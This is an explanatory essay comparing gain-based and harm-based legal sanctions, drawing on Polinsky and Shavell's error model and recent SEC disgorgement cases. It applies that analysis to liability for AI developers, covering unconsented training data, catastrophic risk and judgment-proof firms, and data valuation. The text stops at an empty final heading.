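# Gain-based and harm-based sanctions, and their use against AI harms

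## Two ways to set the size of a sanction

A court or an agency can order a wrongdoer to make a payment set by the loss the victims suffered, which is a harm-based sanction. It can instead order a payment or forfeiture set by what the wrongdoer gained, including costs saved, which is a gain-based sanction. Lawyers and economists have argued over which to use in accident law, contract, pollution control and securities fraud. The question has come up again with the US Federal Trade Commission's orders that make companies delete AI models built with wrongly obtained data.

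In *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, the economists Polinsky and Shavell (1993) ask whether someone who skips a $1,000 precaution, and so causes $10,000 of harm, should owe the $10,000 or the $1,000.

The sanction would be $10,000 if based on harm and $1,000 if based on gain. The person received no money, but skipping the precaution left them $1,000 better off. Gain-based sanctions usually take the legal form of disgorgement, which makes a wrongdoer give up the profits of a wrong. *The Equipoise Effect*, a 2016 essay by the law professor Bert Huang, defines ideal disgorgement as the sum that removes the actor's net gain over the best lawful alternative. In an accident case, that sum can be the money saved by taking too little care.

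Someone deciding whether to take the precaution will also consider the chance of having to pay the sanction. The sanction multiplied by that chance is the person's expected liability, and in Polinsky and Shavell's framework people go ahead with an act when their gain exceeds it. If the chance of paying is one in two, expected liability under the harm measure is $5,000, five times the cost of the precaution, so the person takes it. Under the gain measure expected liability is $500, and skipping the precaution leaves the person $500 ahead on average. Skipping would be profitable under the harm measure only if the chance of paying fell below one in ten, whereas under the gain measure it is profitable at any chance short of certainty, unless the court increases the sanction to account for those who escape paying.

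The same thing happens with acts that only sometimes do harm. Polinsky and Shavell take an act that brings $100 and has a fifty percent chance of causing $500 of harm. The expected harm is $250, so the act is bad on balance. If liability follows only when the harm occurs, the expected liability is $50 under the gain measure, which is too little to deter the act, and $250 under the harm measure, which is enough.

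Whether the person owes anything depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, they are liable only if the court judges that the act did more harm than good. Skipping a $1,000 precaution that would have prevented $10,000 of harm is negligent. If the precaution had cost $15,000, skipping it would have saved more than the harm it caused, and the person would owe nothing. Under strict liability, the person pays for all the harm they cause, whether or not the act was justified.

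The two measures lead to very different results under strict liability. Suppose again that the precaution costs $15,000 and the harm is $10,000. A person facing a harm-based sanction will skip the precaution, pay the $10,000 and save $5,000, which economists consider the right result. A gain-based sanction would take the whole $15,000 saving and leave the person no reason to skip the precaution. Economists call this overdeterrence, meaning that a sanction stops an act whose gain exceeds its harm. (Underdeterrence is the opposite failure, in which a sanction is too weak to stop an act whose harm exceeds its gain.) Polinsky and Shavell were not surprised that the law does not appear to use the gain measure under strict liability.

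### What a sanction is for

The choice of measure reflects a disagreement about what sanctions are for. On one view, a sanction should make the actor bear the harm, so that only acts whose benefits outweigh their harm go ahead. Legal scholars call this optimal deterrence. It suits activities that do some good and some damage, such as driving or running a factory. Many economists would include breaking a contract. Huang quotes a Utah Supreme Court decision under which a party that breaks a contract may keep any profit left after it has fully compensated the other side.

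The other aim, called complete deterrence, is to stop the act altogether by taking the profit out of it. It suits acts that nobody wants in any quantity. Fraud and theft are the standard cases, since few people would count the thief's takings as a benefit to weigh against the victim's loss. The legal economist Robert Cooter argued, in an article that Huang cites, that the injurer's gain is the right baseline for damages for forbidden acts of this kind.

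The two aims conflicted in a dispute over river water. Nebraska took water that belonged to Kansas under an agreement between the states, and the official who heard the evidence estimated that Nebraska's profit was probably several times Kansas's loss. Damages for the loss alone would have left Nebraska with a large profit and free to do it again, which may be acceptable to someone who wants water to go where it is worth most. The US Supreme Court wanted to guard against a repeat, so in 2015 it added a partial disgorgement award roughly half the size of the damages. Huang notes that even the two sums together were probably well short of Nebraska's full profit.

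The choice between harm and gain as the measure only loosely matches the choice between pricing an act and stopping it. A harm-based sanction also stops an act completely whenever the harm is larger than the gain, as the $10,000 sanction does in the opening example. Disgorgement by itself deters less than its reputation suggests. Huang points out that a person who expects to hand over exactly the net gain expects to break even, so something else, such as legal fees, has to deter them. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the sanction takes the gain "or a little more". With that assumption, the two measures deter equally well under a negligence rule if the court always assesses harm and gain correctly. Their formal model, published in 1994, is about what happens when the court assesses harm or gain incorrectly.

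### Harm and gain in US law

American law has never used only one measure. In tort (the law of accidents and other civil wrongs) and in contract, liability is generally based on the victim's loss. The defendant's gain plays a smaller role. In 1991 the Supreme Court approved a list of factors for setting punitive damages that included how profitable the misconduct was, and a party that breaks a contract sometimes has to return what it received.

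Public enforcement mixes gain-based and harm-based sanctions more freely. Polinsky and Shavell surveyed the law as it stood in 1993 and found that, under federal sentencing guidelines, courts were to consider both the victim's loss and the defendant's gain. A racketeering statute allowed fines of up to twice the gross profits. Congress had set penalties for some polluters at no less than the economic value of their delay in complying. That is a gain-based sanction aimed at a saved cost, much like the saving from the skipped precaution.

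The largest user of the gain measure is probably the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*, by Cadigan, Shah and Skey of the law firm Cooley, puts the disgorgement and interest that the SEC won in court orders and other proceedings in fiscal year 2025 at $10.8 billion, though much of it came from a single long-running case. For decades no statute expressly gave the SEC the power to ask a court for disgorgement. It began persuading judges to order it in the 1970s, and over time the orders went beyond their rationale. Some took more than the defendant had made, and much of the money went to the Treasury instead of to investors.

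The modern limits come from the Supreme Court's *Liu v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2020). Charles Liu and his wife, Xin Wang, had raised nearly $27 million from foreigners who hoped to gain US residence by investing, and had promised to build a cancer-treatment center. Nearly $20 million went to supposed marketing costs and salaries, and Liu diverted much of that to personal accounts and to a company Wang controlled. The trial court ordered the couple to give up everything they had raised, less the $234,899 still in the project's accounts, and allowed no deduction for what they had spent.

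The Supreme Court sent the case back by eight votes to one. The statute let the SEC seek "equitable relief". Equity is a body of remedies that English and American courts long administered separately from the common law, and it does not impose penalties. The Court concluded from that history that the award may not exceed the wrongdoer's net profits, so a court must subtract legitimate expenses. The award must also be "awarded for victims", which requires more than the public's general benefit from seeing a fraudster lose money.

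If a whole business is a fraud, its owner cannot call the profits a salary and deduct them as a legitimate expense. But some of Liu's money paid for a lease and cancer-treatment equipment, and the Court thought those purchases arguably had value apart from the fraud. The Court also warned against making one person liable for profits that went to another, unless the two were partners in the wrongdoing.

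The net-profit limit keeps the SEC's remedy near the break-even point that Huang describes. Making fraud lose money on average requires other sanctions, chiefly the civil penalties that the SEC can seek in the same lawsuit. The trial court had imposed a civil penalty on Liu and Wang at the highest level the law allowed.

*Liu* left unclear whether an investor who has lost no money is a "victim" who can be awarded anything. Appeals courts disagreed, and the Supreme Court settled the question in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* on June 4, 2026. Ongkaruck Sripetch had taken part in fraudulent schemes involving at least 20 penny-stock companies. In some of them, he and his partners acquired cheap shares, promoted the company, and sold once the price had risen. He accepted a judgment against him, but when the SEC asked for more than $4.1 million in disgorgement, he objected that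 the agency had no evidence that investors had lost money.

A unanimous Court held that the SEC did not need to prove financial loss. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion starts by distinguishing damages, which courts measure by the plaintiff's loss, from equity's profit-stripping remedies, which they measure by the defendant's gain. To claim the gain, a person must show that the defendant interfered with a legally protected interest, but not that the interference left them poorer.

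The opinion illustrates this with several old state cases. A Kentucky man opened a cave to tourists, about a third of which lay beneath a neighbor's land. The neighbor had no way into the cave and lost nothing from the tours, but in 1936 a court awarded him a third of the profits. A Virginia coal company with permission to haul coal from one tract across a man's property also hauled coal from other tracts. The landowner admitted to almost no damage and collected $500. In Washington State, a firm used another party's egg-washing machine without asking, when the owner had no use for it, and had to give the owner its profits.

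Sripetch argued that disgorgement is supposed to restore the status quo, and that there was nothing to restore for investors who had lost nothing. Gorsuch answered that a court in such a case can choose between two status quos. It can return the wrongdoer to where he started, or let him keep the proceeds because the victim's finances have not changed. Gorsuch wrote that equity traditionally prefers to take the proceeds from the wrongdoer.

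The ruling concerns the SEC's powers and has no bearing on which measure deters better. Gorsuch relied on the history of equity and did not compare the two measures' effects on potential fraudsters. Some of his examples fit poorly with the economists' approach. The cave tours made money and did the neighbor no harm, so they were worthwhile by Polinsky and Shavell's test, and a harm-based sanction of zero would have let them continue. The Kentucky court instead took a third of the profits because the neighbor owned a third of the cave.

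The Supreme Court left three questions open. Congress had named disgorgement in the securities statute about six months after *Liu*, and the SEC reads the new wording as removing its duty to award the money for victims, which would let the government keep it. The justices assumed for the sake of argument that the duty still applied, but did not decide whether it does. They also did not say what should happen when returning the money to investors is not feasible, or whether the SEC may seek disgorgement for violations that invade no investor's protected interests.

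It is also unsettled whether a judge or a jury should decide on disgorgement. In a concurrence to the Supreme Court's opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that Congress has turned disgorgement into an ordinary legal remedy, which would entitle defendants to a jury. Appeals courts have split on the point. Thomas thought the SEC's practice looked like a system of fines, because in 2024 it obtained orders for $6.1 billion and returned $345 million to victims. The SEC said at oral argument that it had collected less than $6.1 billion, and that it earmarks 88 percent of what it collects for distribution. Where the money goes matters a great deal to investors but has very little effect on deterrence, since a fraudster loses the same amount either way. Expected liability depends on how much the SEC collects, and its lawyer could not give that figure.

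## The 1994 result: why errors about gain cost more than errors about harm

Polinsky and Shavell model people who each decide whether to commit a single act. The act brings the person a gain, g, and causes someone else a harm, h. Both amounts vary from person to person, and each person knows their own g and h. The court observes only g + γ and h + η, where γ and η are its legal errors about gain and harm. Each error averages zero, so the court's overestimates and underestimates cancel out over many cases, and the two errors are independent.

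Everyone in the model is risk-neutral. In an example from *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002), a risk-neutral person treats a 10 percent chance of paying $100,000 as equivalent to paying $10,000 for certain. A person commits the act if their gain, g, exceeds their expected liability, and otherwise refrains. Social welfare is the total gain from the acts people commit minus the total harm, so it is highest when everyone whose gain exceeds the harm commits the act and everyone else refrains.

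A court that makes no errors can reach this outcome with either measure under a negligence rule. Under strict liability, it can do so only with the harm measure, because a gain-based sanction also stops worthwhile acts.

Court errors also affect the two sanctions differently under the negligence rule. Suppose a person gains $1,000 from an act and the court estimates the gain at $950. Under a gain-based sanction, the person pays $950 and keeps $50, so the act is profitable whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. Under a harm-based sanction, an act that caused $200,000 of harm would be profitable only if the court assessed that harm at less than $1,000.

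When a court makes a small error about harm, the sanction may fail to deter a harmful act, but only one whose harm slightly exceeds the gain. If the gain is $1,000, the true harm is $1,050 and the court assesses the harm at $980, the person goes ahead and society loses $50.

### One million people

Polinsky and Shavell illustrate the difference with an imaginary population of one million. Gains range from $1 to $100 in whole dollars, with every amount equally common. Harms have the same range and are unrelated to gains. The court's errors are also in whole dollars, evenly spread up to a maximum. People know before they act what error the court will make in their case.

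| Largest error about gain | Largest error about harm | Welfare with a gain-based sanction | Welfare with a harm-based sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $16.665 million | $16.665 million |
| $1 | $1 | $11.270 million | $16.658 million |
| $1 | $25 | $10.795 million | $15.948 million |

One-dollar errors eliminate 32 percent of the possible welfare under the gain measure and less than 1 percent under the harm measure.

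The 32 percent loss can be worked out by hand. If everyone whose harm exceeds their gain went ahead, society would lose $16.665 million, because the harmful acts in this population are a mirror image of the worthwhile ones. The court's figure for gain is a dollar too low, exactly right or a dollar too high, each about a third of the time. When it is too low, a person can make a dollar from a harmful act, so about a third of the potential harmful acts take place, and society loses about a third of $16.665 million, or $5.555 million.

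Two small corrections give the exact figure. The simulation does not allow an assessed gain below $1, so the court cannot underestimate a true gain of $1. This reduces the loss by $0.165 million. The court also wrongly clears a few people whose harm is a dollar or two above their gain, which adds $0.005 million. The total loss is $5.395 million, leaving $11.270 million. Roughly 160,000 people commit a harmful act to gain $1 each, and the average act costs society about $33.

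Under the harm measure, the same errors cost about $7,000 in all. Only people whose gain and harm are within $2 of each other make the wrong choice.

Raising the largest error about harm to $25 reduces welfare under both measures. A court that applies a negligence rule must compare gain with harm to decide liability, so it needs an estimate of the harm even if the sanction depends only on the gain. When the court makes errors only about harm, and people foresee them, the two measures give identical results under negligence, because anyone the court finds negligent gains less than the assessed harm, and either payment is enough to stop them.

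### Errors that people foresee

The harm measure is not always better. Suppose an act has a gain of $100 and a harm of $90, but a court will assess them at $95 and $120 and wrongly find the person negligent. A harm-based sanction of $120 would deter this worthwhile act, while a gain-based sanction of $95 would not. Polinsky and Shavell therefore claim only that, when people foresee the court's errors, the harm measure is better if the largest possible error about harm is small enough, regardless of the size of errors about gain. They give no general figure for how small it must be.

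The proof starts with a court that makes errors only about gain. Under the harm measure, people the court finds negligent face a payment of exactly h and make the right choice. Under the gain measure, they go ahead whenever the court underestimates their gain. So the harm measure is better when there are no errors about harm, and it remains better when those errors are very small because its results change gradually as they grow.

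The same argument does not apply to errors about gain. A court might become much more accurate about gain but still underestimate it in a third of cases. The people in those cases would still profit from the act, if only by a cent, so they would go ahead and do as much harm as before. Greater accuracy about gain therefore helps only if it makes underestimates rarer, while any improvement in estimating harm narrows the range of harmful acts that go undeterred.

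Under strict liability, foreseen errors rank similarly, but the gain measure does even worse. People go ahead if the court underestimates their gain and refrain otherwise, whether or not the benefit exceeds the harm. With $1 errors about gain in the population of one million, the good and bad acts would roughly cancel out, leaving almost none of the $16.665 million.

### Errors that people do not foresee

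People who cannot predict the court's error compare their gain with their expected liability, which is the chance that the court will find them negligent multiplied by the average sanction if it does. A court finds negligence only when it estimates the gain to be less than the harm, so the average sanction is always lower under the gain measure. The choice of measure therefore matters only to people whose gain falls between the two expected liabilities, who act under the gain measure and refrain under the harm measure.

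The harm measure deters only people who should refrain. Someone whom the court would always hold liable expects to pay the actual harm, h, because the errors cancel out on average. Someone whom it might clear expects to pay no more than h. If a person's gain is below that expected payment, it is also below h, so the act is harmful on balance. When people do not foresee the errors, the harm measure is therefore at least as good as the gain measure, however large the errors are. Under strict liability, the harm measure gives the ideal result because expected liability is exactly h, while the gain measure stops everyone.

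This ranking is firmer than the one for foreseen errors, but under negligence the difference can be tiny. Polinsky and Shavell report no simulation for the unforeseen case. With the same million people and errors of at most $1, the loss under the gain measure works out at about $30,000, or 0.2 percent of the possible welfare. The loss is small because most people with harmful acts are certain to be found negligent and expect to pay exactly what they gain, so they refrain. The 32 percent loss depends on people knowing that the court will underestimate their gain. Such knowledge seems plausible for a firm that keeps its own accounts and has seen how a regulator estimates costs, but much less so for a careless driver.

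Still, these people refrain only because the model assumes that anyone who expects to break even will refrain. Huang has the same worry about disgorgement. With a 1 percent chance of escaping payment, everyone's expected liability under the gain measure would be less than their gain. All one million people would act, even if the court never made an error, and welfare would drop to zero because total gains equal total harms in this population. Under the harm measure, the same chance would not change anyone's decision.

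### What the model leaves out

In the model, every act is certain to cause harm. If harm is only possible, the gain measure deters too little even without legal error, as in Polinsky and Shavell's example of the $100 gain. A court can correct for this by increasing the sanction. Shavell shows that if victims sue over only half of all $10,000 losses, damages of $20,000 restore the right incentive. Cooter and Porat (2015), in *Disgorgement Damages for Accidents*, propose the equivalent correction for gain-based damages. To make the correction, the court must also estimate the probability.

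The best practical argument for the gain measure is that gain is sometimes easier to calculate. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a polluter who has not installed control equipment. An agency can look up the price of the equipment more easily than it can value the damage to people living downwind. They still think the gain measure could be a mistake here. If the equipment would have cost more than the agency believes, the polluter profits by not installing it, however much damage the pollution does. If the harm is large compared with the saving, a sanction based on a rough estimate of the harm would probably be enough to deter the polluter.

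Polinsky and Shavell's model also leaves out what victims do to protect themselves. Including these precautions would favor the gain measure under a negligence rule, since victims who expect less compensation have more reason to be careful. Under strict liability it could favor either measure, because the gain may be larger or smaller than the harm. Polinsky and Shavell give this little weight because the law already limits what victims can recover if they did not make reasonable efforts to avoid harm.

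They treat risk aversion in much the same way. It favors the harm measure, which aims to compensate victims in full, if victims dislike risk more than injurers do, and the gain measure, which takes away only what injurers gained, if injurers dislike it more. Insurance makes risk aversion less important for both groups.

Most precautions are a matter of degree, but people in the 1994 model either commit the act or do not. Shavell has an example in which moderate care costs 3, high care costs 5, and an accident does 100 of damage. Moderate care is best for society, but because the court sometimes misjudges the level of care, an injurer who takes moderate care has a one-in-three chance of being held negligent after an accident. Taking high care reduces the injurer's total expected cost from 6.3 to 5.45, so the injurer takes too much care. A large harm-based sanction can therefore overdeter when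 findings of negligence are unreliable, an effect the 1994 model does not capture.

### Gain plus a margin

Because litigation is expensive, Polinsky and Shavell suggest a compromise. They report that in American tort cases other than those over car accidents, the two sides together spent nearly a dollar on legal fees and related expenses for every dollar of liability. If larger sanctions cost more to impose, a smaller one that deters equally well is preferable. They propose that under a negligence rule, the court could charge the gain plus an extra amount large enough to make the act very probably unprofitable, even if the court had underestimated the gain.

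When a $1,000 gain is assessed at $950, a margin of $100 would raise the payment to $1,050. The person would then lose $50 by acting, and the sanction would still be far below a harm of $200,000. In the population of one million with $1 errors, a margin of $2 would restore welfare to $16.658 million, the same as under the harm measure.

To choose the margin, the court has to know roughly how large its errors about gain can be. It also has to be reasonably sure that the total stays below the harm, since otherwise the saving in costs disappears. The rule is no use under strict liability, where the plain gain measure already deters too many worthwhile acts.

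*The Best Welfare Point* (Sher, 2017) proposes combining the measures differently, by making injurers pay for the harm plus half of any remaining profit. Sher argues that this is less sensitive to court errors than a payment for harm alone. It reduces the injurer's profit when a court underestimates the harm, but does not always change the injurer's decision. If an act brings $95 and does $100 of harm, and the court assesses the harm at $90, the injurer pays $92.50 and still makes a profit of $2.50.

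### Errors about harm that do not average zero

The case for the harm measure depends most on the assumption that errors about harm average zero. Shavell shows why the average matters with an accident that has a 10 percent chance of happening if no precaution is taken. The loss is usually 100 but is 500 in one accident out of five, so the average loss is 180 and the expected loss is 18. A court that cannot tell large losses from small ones can award 180 every time, and injurers will still take any precaution that costs less than 18. If the court instead awards 100 every time, expected liability falls to 10, and injurers skip precautions costing between 10 and 18 that they should take.

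In *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, Kaplow and Shavell (1996) argue that it has no social value for courts to measure harm precisely in each case, to the extent that injurers do not know what harm they might cause when they choose their precautions. Precise measurement can still help by encouraging injurers to learn about the risks.

For some kinds of harm, courts' estimates are too low on average. Shavell notes that courts do not usually compensate emotional distress unless the victim also has a physical injury. Awards for the death of a child are usually small because they reflect the financial support the parents would have received from the child later in life, which is often nothing. Shavell wonders whether toy manufacturers have enough incentive to prevent fatal accidents.

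Errors that average zero across all disputes may not average zero in the cases that reach court. Rasmusen (1995), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Error in Tort Awards*, points out that victims are more likely to sue if they expect the court to overestimate their loss, so awards would tend to be too high. Injurers do not necessarily pay too much overall, because they pay nothing to victims who don't sue. Rasmusen finds that when victims cannot predict the error, a court should sometimes adjust its estimate upward, because a victim's willingness to sue over an apparently small loss suggests that the true loss is larger.

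A low estimate of harm is less likely to undermine a harm-based sanction when the harm far exceeds the gain. If a court counts only a tenth of a $200,000 harm, the $20,000 sanction is still more than enough to deter someone who would gain $1,000. If it counts only a tenth of a $5,000 harm, the sanction is $500, and the same person would still profit from the act.

Switching to the gain measure would not help in the second case under a negligence rule. A court that sees a $1,000 gain and only $500 of harm will conclude that the act did more good than harm and order no payment. Polinsky and Shavell say the negligent acts in their model can be thought of as crimes or breaches of regulations, but the court in the model still imposes a sanction only when the assessed harm exceeds the assessed gain. Many real prohibitions apply whatever the harm. A court can order a payment for breaking one of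 these without first estimating the harm, and the gain measure then has a clear advantage if the estimate would be far too low. In the second case, the harm-based sanction would be $500 and leave a profit of $500, while a sanction of the $1,000 gain plus a margin would make the act unprofitable.

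## Using gain as the measure when harm is hard to estimate

Suppose a company trains an AI model on the personal records of ten million people without asking for their consent, and each person suffers a loss of privacy that they would have paid 30 cents to avoid. The total harm is $3 million, which exceeds the $1 million the company saved by not asking. But hardly anyone sues over 30 cents, and a person who did would struggle to prove the figure.

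In American courts, Huang writes, a plaintiff who cannot show the amount of a loss with "reasonable certainty" may recover nothing, even when the loss is real. In one New York case, a publisher broke its promise to publish a playwright's book. The playwright could not show what royalties the book would have earned, so the court awarded only nominal damages. Emotional harms and future harms are also hard to value, and a leaked medical record can cause both.

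Other AI harms are hard to trace. If a scammer clones someone's voice, the victim may never learn who did it or which voice generator they used, and cannot collect damages without a defendant to name.

Polinsky and Shavell's 1994 model assumes that errors in estimating harm average zero, which is unlikely here. Courts leave out some real losses under the reasonable-certainty rule, and the rule gives them no reason to make up for this by awarding too much in other cases.

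Very large accidents cause a similar shortfall even when the court measures the harm perfectly, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if its assets would not cover the damages. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether leading AI companies would be judgment-proof if courts held them liable for about $20 billion, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover.

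### Dividing the gain by the chance of paying

Cooter and Porat propose a gain-based measure that does not require an estimate of the harm. Damages equal what the injurer gained by not taking the precaution, divided by the probability of liability. If a company saves $1 million by not obtaining consent and the chance of liability is 20 percent, damages are $5 million. The company's expected liability is then $1 million, the same amount it saved.

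*Disgorgement for Accidents*, a 2014 version of the article, describes this payment as the smallest liability that deters careless conduct and lists measurability among its advantages. The payment is usually smaller than compensation, so it also discourages the underlying activity less, which is useful if the activity benefits people who do not pay for it. The court must still decide that the company should have taken the precaution, which is simplest when a statute requires consent.

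Suppose the true chance of liability is 10 percent, but the court still uses 20 percent and orders $5 million. Expected liability falls to $500,000, so the company skips consent and is $500,000 better off on average. It would do so even if the harm were $300 million. The 1994 objection to the gain measure therefore also applies to errors in the probability, which is often harder to check than the gain. A company's accounts may show what it saved, but the chance of liability depends partly on wrongs that nobody detected.

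If the court increases a harm-based sanction in the same way, the sanction can still deter the company despite a larger error in the estimated chance of liability. Dividing the $3 million harm by 20 percent gives damages of $15 million. If the true chance is 10 percent, the expected liability is $1.5 million, still more than the cost of consent. The company would skip consent only if the true chance were below about 6.7 percent. But this assumes that the court knows the harm. If the court counted only a tenth of the harm, damages would be $1.5 million, and the company would skip consent even if the court had the probability right.

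A court unsure of the probability can use the lowest plausible figure. If it thinks the probability is between 10 and 20 percent, it can use 10 percent and set damages at $10 million. This works like the margin that Polinsky and Shavell suggest adding to the gain. The larger award does not deter worthwhile activity as long as the company can avoid liability by obtaining consent.

Cooter and Porat distinguish three forms of these damages. All three create the same incentives but require different information, so a court can choose the one that suits its evidence. Huang mentions a related approach, in which the court considers the actor's whole course of conduct, including gains from occasions when no harm followed. If a company skipped consent for five datasets and a regulator caught it over one, it would pay its gains from all five. The regulator would need records of the other four, and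 the sanction would still be too low if the company had a good chance of escaping any sanction.

### Using disgorgement some of the time

Huang would keep harm-based damages but let courts substitute disgorgement in some cases where harm is hard to measure. Someone who disgorges exactly their gain breaks even, so adding a chance of disgorgement shrinks the expected profit or loss from an act without turning a loss into a profit. If the gain is g, the harm is h, and the court awards harm-based damages with probability p and otherwise orders disgorgement, the expected payoff is p(g − h), which is positive only when the gain exceeds the harm.

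In the consent example, the gain g is $1 million and the harm h is $3 million. Suppose the company is certain to be liable, with a 50 percent chance of each remedy. Harm-based damages would leave it $2 million worse off, and disgorgement would leave it with no gain or loss. It therefore expects to lose $1 million by skipping consent, so it asks for consent. If getting consent cost $4 million instead, the company would expect to gain $500,000 by skipping it and would do so, which is the right decision by the economists' test. The court never has to compare harm with gain, so mixing the two remedies works under strict liability, where disgorgement alone would remove the reward for worthwhile acts.

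Mixing the two remedies also makes errors about gain less damaging. Suppose the court underestimates the company's gain by $100,000 whenever it orders disgorgement. If disgorgement were the only remedy, the company would keep that $100,000 and skip consent. With a 50 percent chance of each remedy, it expects to lose $950,000 by skipping consent, so it still asks for it. At those odds, the error changes the decision only if the harm exceeds the gain by less than $100,000. The error matters more as disgorgement becomes more likely, and in this example the company would skip consent if the chance of harm-based damages fell below about 4.8 percent.

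Huang's argument requires that the company not know which remedy it will face. If courts have never put a price on a certain kind of privacy loss, the company's lawyers can predict that the court will order disgorgement. The company then expects to break even however much harm it does, or to keep $100,000 if the court makes the same underestimate. Huang states this condition plainly, but it means the argument doesn't cover the harms that most need a substitute measure.

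Partial foresight can also weaken deterrence. Suppose a company thinks its use of data is equally likely to do $500,000 of harm to a few identifiable people or $5.5 million of harm spread over millions. The average is still $3 million. If courts can estimate only the concentrated harm and order disgorgement for the rest, the company has an even chance of gaining $500,000 or breaking even, so it goes ahead. Huang proposes that courts substitute disgorgement in a way that companies do not expect to depend on the size of the harm, but that would be difficult if the largest AI harms were also the most widely spread.

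A regulator can avoid the need for uncertainty by combining the two measures in one penalty. In Huang's example, contaminated spinach makes a hundred people ill, and the agency can value the harm to only ten. It fines the company the losses of those ten plus 90 percent of what the company saved by not inspecting the spinach. In the consent example, a regulator that could value only a tenth of the privacy losses would charge $300,000 for those losses plus $900,000, which is 90 percent of the $1 million the company saved by not obtaining consent. The total of $1.2 million is more than the company saved, so it would not profit even if it foresaw the penalty. If the regulator underestimated the saving at $900,000, the penalty would be $1.11 million and would still deter.

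The people whose losses the regulator prices must be typical of the others harmed. With such a sample, the regulator could also multiply the sample's losses by ten and charge the full $3 million. The combined penalty is smaller and leads the company to the same decision, but the regulator can't set either penalty if nobody can price any of the losses.

### Accidents too large to pay for

Suppose an AI model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $100 million precaution would prevent it. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the precaution is well worth taking. But a developer worth $20 billion cannot lose more than that, so its expected liability is only $20 million, and it skips the precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an article in Noema magazine, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Once the damages are enough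 to bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to avoid causing more harm.

Cooter and Porat's measure has the same limitation. Dividing the $100 million saving by one in a thousand gives damages of $100 billion, five times what the developer has. A smaller payment would not deter the developer, and it cannot pay more than it has, so no payment owed only after the disaster can deter it.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller, related accident reaches court. Suppose that skipping a $100 million precaution risks a catastrophe and also creates a one-in-ten chance of a smaller accident. Punitive damages of $10 billion for the smaller accident would bring the developer's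 expected liability to at least $1 billion, so the developer would rather pay for the precaution. These damages are harm-based in the sense that their size depends on the harm the developer risked.

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an online essay summarizing the proposal, Weil argues that current US law falls short because it requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, and would apply strict liability instead. By February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk by Weil, the proposal also included compulsory liability insurance, with requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

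*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that this use of punitive damages has no precedent and may violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. It also argues that developers might not take more care, because the damages would be a very noisy signal of what they should do. This is a serious problem because the $10 billion figure depends on estimates of the chance and size of a catastrophe that has never happened. If a jury put the chance at one in 100,000, it would award $100 million, which would add only $10 million to the developer's expected liability.

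Developers might also prevent the smaller accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. In the example, a $5 million filter that stopped only the smaller accidents would save the developer far more in expected liability than it cost. Weil accepts that this could happen and wants the formula to give heavy weight to how closely the harm before the court is linked to the uninsurable risk. Punitive damages would then be largest where preventing the smaller accident also does most to prevent the catastrophe. This correction is sensible, but it requires the court to estimate another quantity.

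Some alternatives rely more on insurance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes making the government the insurer of last resort, but notes that governments would be judgment-proof too for risks to human existence. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on nuclear power law and would make developers strictly and exclusively liable for critical accidents, up to a cap. The paper points out that a company's solvency already limits its liability in practice, so a cap may invite less carelessness than it seems to.

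Others would rely mainly on regulation. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the core policy problem. In the trillion-dollar example, a regulator could require the $100 million precaution, which would work even if the developer couldn't pay for a disaster. But the regulator would have to know which precaution to require, while a developer facing liability has a reason to find out.

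### Measuring what a developer gained

Gain-based sanctions are more promising when a company takes data without permission, because the sums are usually smaller and the wrong does not depend on a rare accident. The gain can still be hard to measure. Huang reports that estimates of Nebraska's gain in the dispute over Kansas's river water ranged from $25 million to $61 million.

The cost a company saved is usually the simplest part of its gain to estimate. A court could estimate the cost of contacting ten million people for permission, but it would also need to know how many would have refused or asked for payment. If the company could have bought similar records lawfully, its gain is the extra cost of buying them. If no substitute existed, the court would have to compare the company's actual profits with what it would have earned from a model trained on less data.

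Copyright courts face a similar problem when they decide how much of an infringer's profit came from the copied work. *More Blurred Lines on Downstream Infringement and the Disgorgement of Profits* (2024) quotes a description of the "fiendish difficulties", which courts have handled case by case rather than with firm rules.

Data valuation is the study of what individual datasets contribute to a machine-learning model. The most direct test is to retrain the model without a dataset and compare the results, but for a large model this can take nearly as much computation as the original training. Other methods use less computation by estimating the effect without full retraining.

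Even an exact measure of a dataset's contribution depends on what other data the model was trained on. Suppose either of two similar datasets would raise a model's test score by ten points, and the two together would raise it by eleven. Removing one lowers the score by only one point. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages a dataset's contribution over every order in which the developer could add the data, credits each with 5.5 points. A company that took both datasets unlawfully gained eleven points, while one that held the second lawfully gained only one point by taking the first. To convert the points into dollars, a court would still have to estimate what customers would have paid for a slightly worse model, which it cannot determine from test scores.

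A developer that loses money can still gain from a wrong. If it lost $500 million in a year but would have lost $501 million had it paid for consent, it gained $1 million. Huang's definition of disgorgement covers that saving because it compares the developer's position with its best lawful alternative, whereas a court that looked only for net profits would find nothing to take.

Some gains do not show up in the accounts until later. Huang describes an advertising firm that breaks a contract to work for a client that is becoming more successful. Even if the firm gives up the immediate profits, it keeps a valuable relationship. An AI developer that used data without permission to launch a product early might likewise keep the users it attracted. If courts miss such gains, they will tend to underestimate the total, and developers will know that they do.

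### Paying for training data

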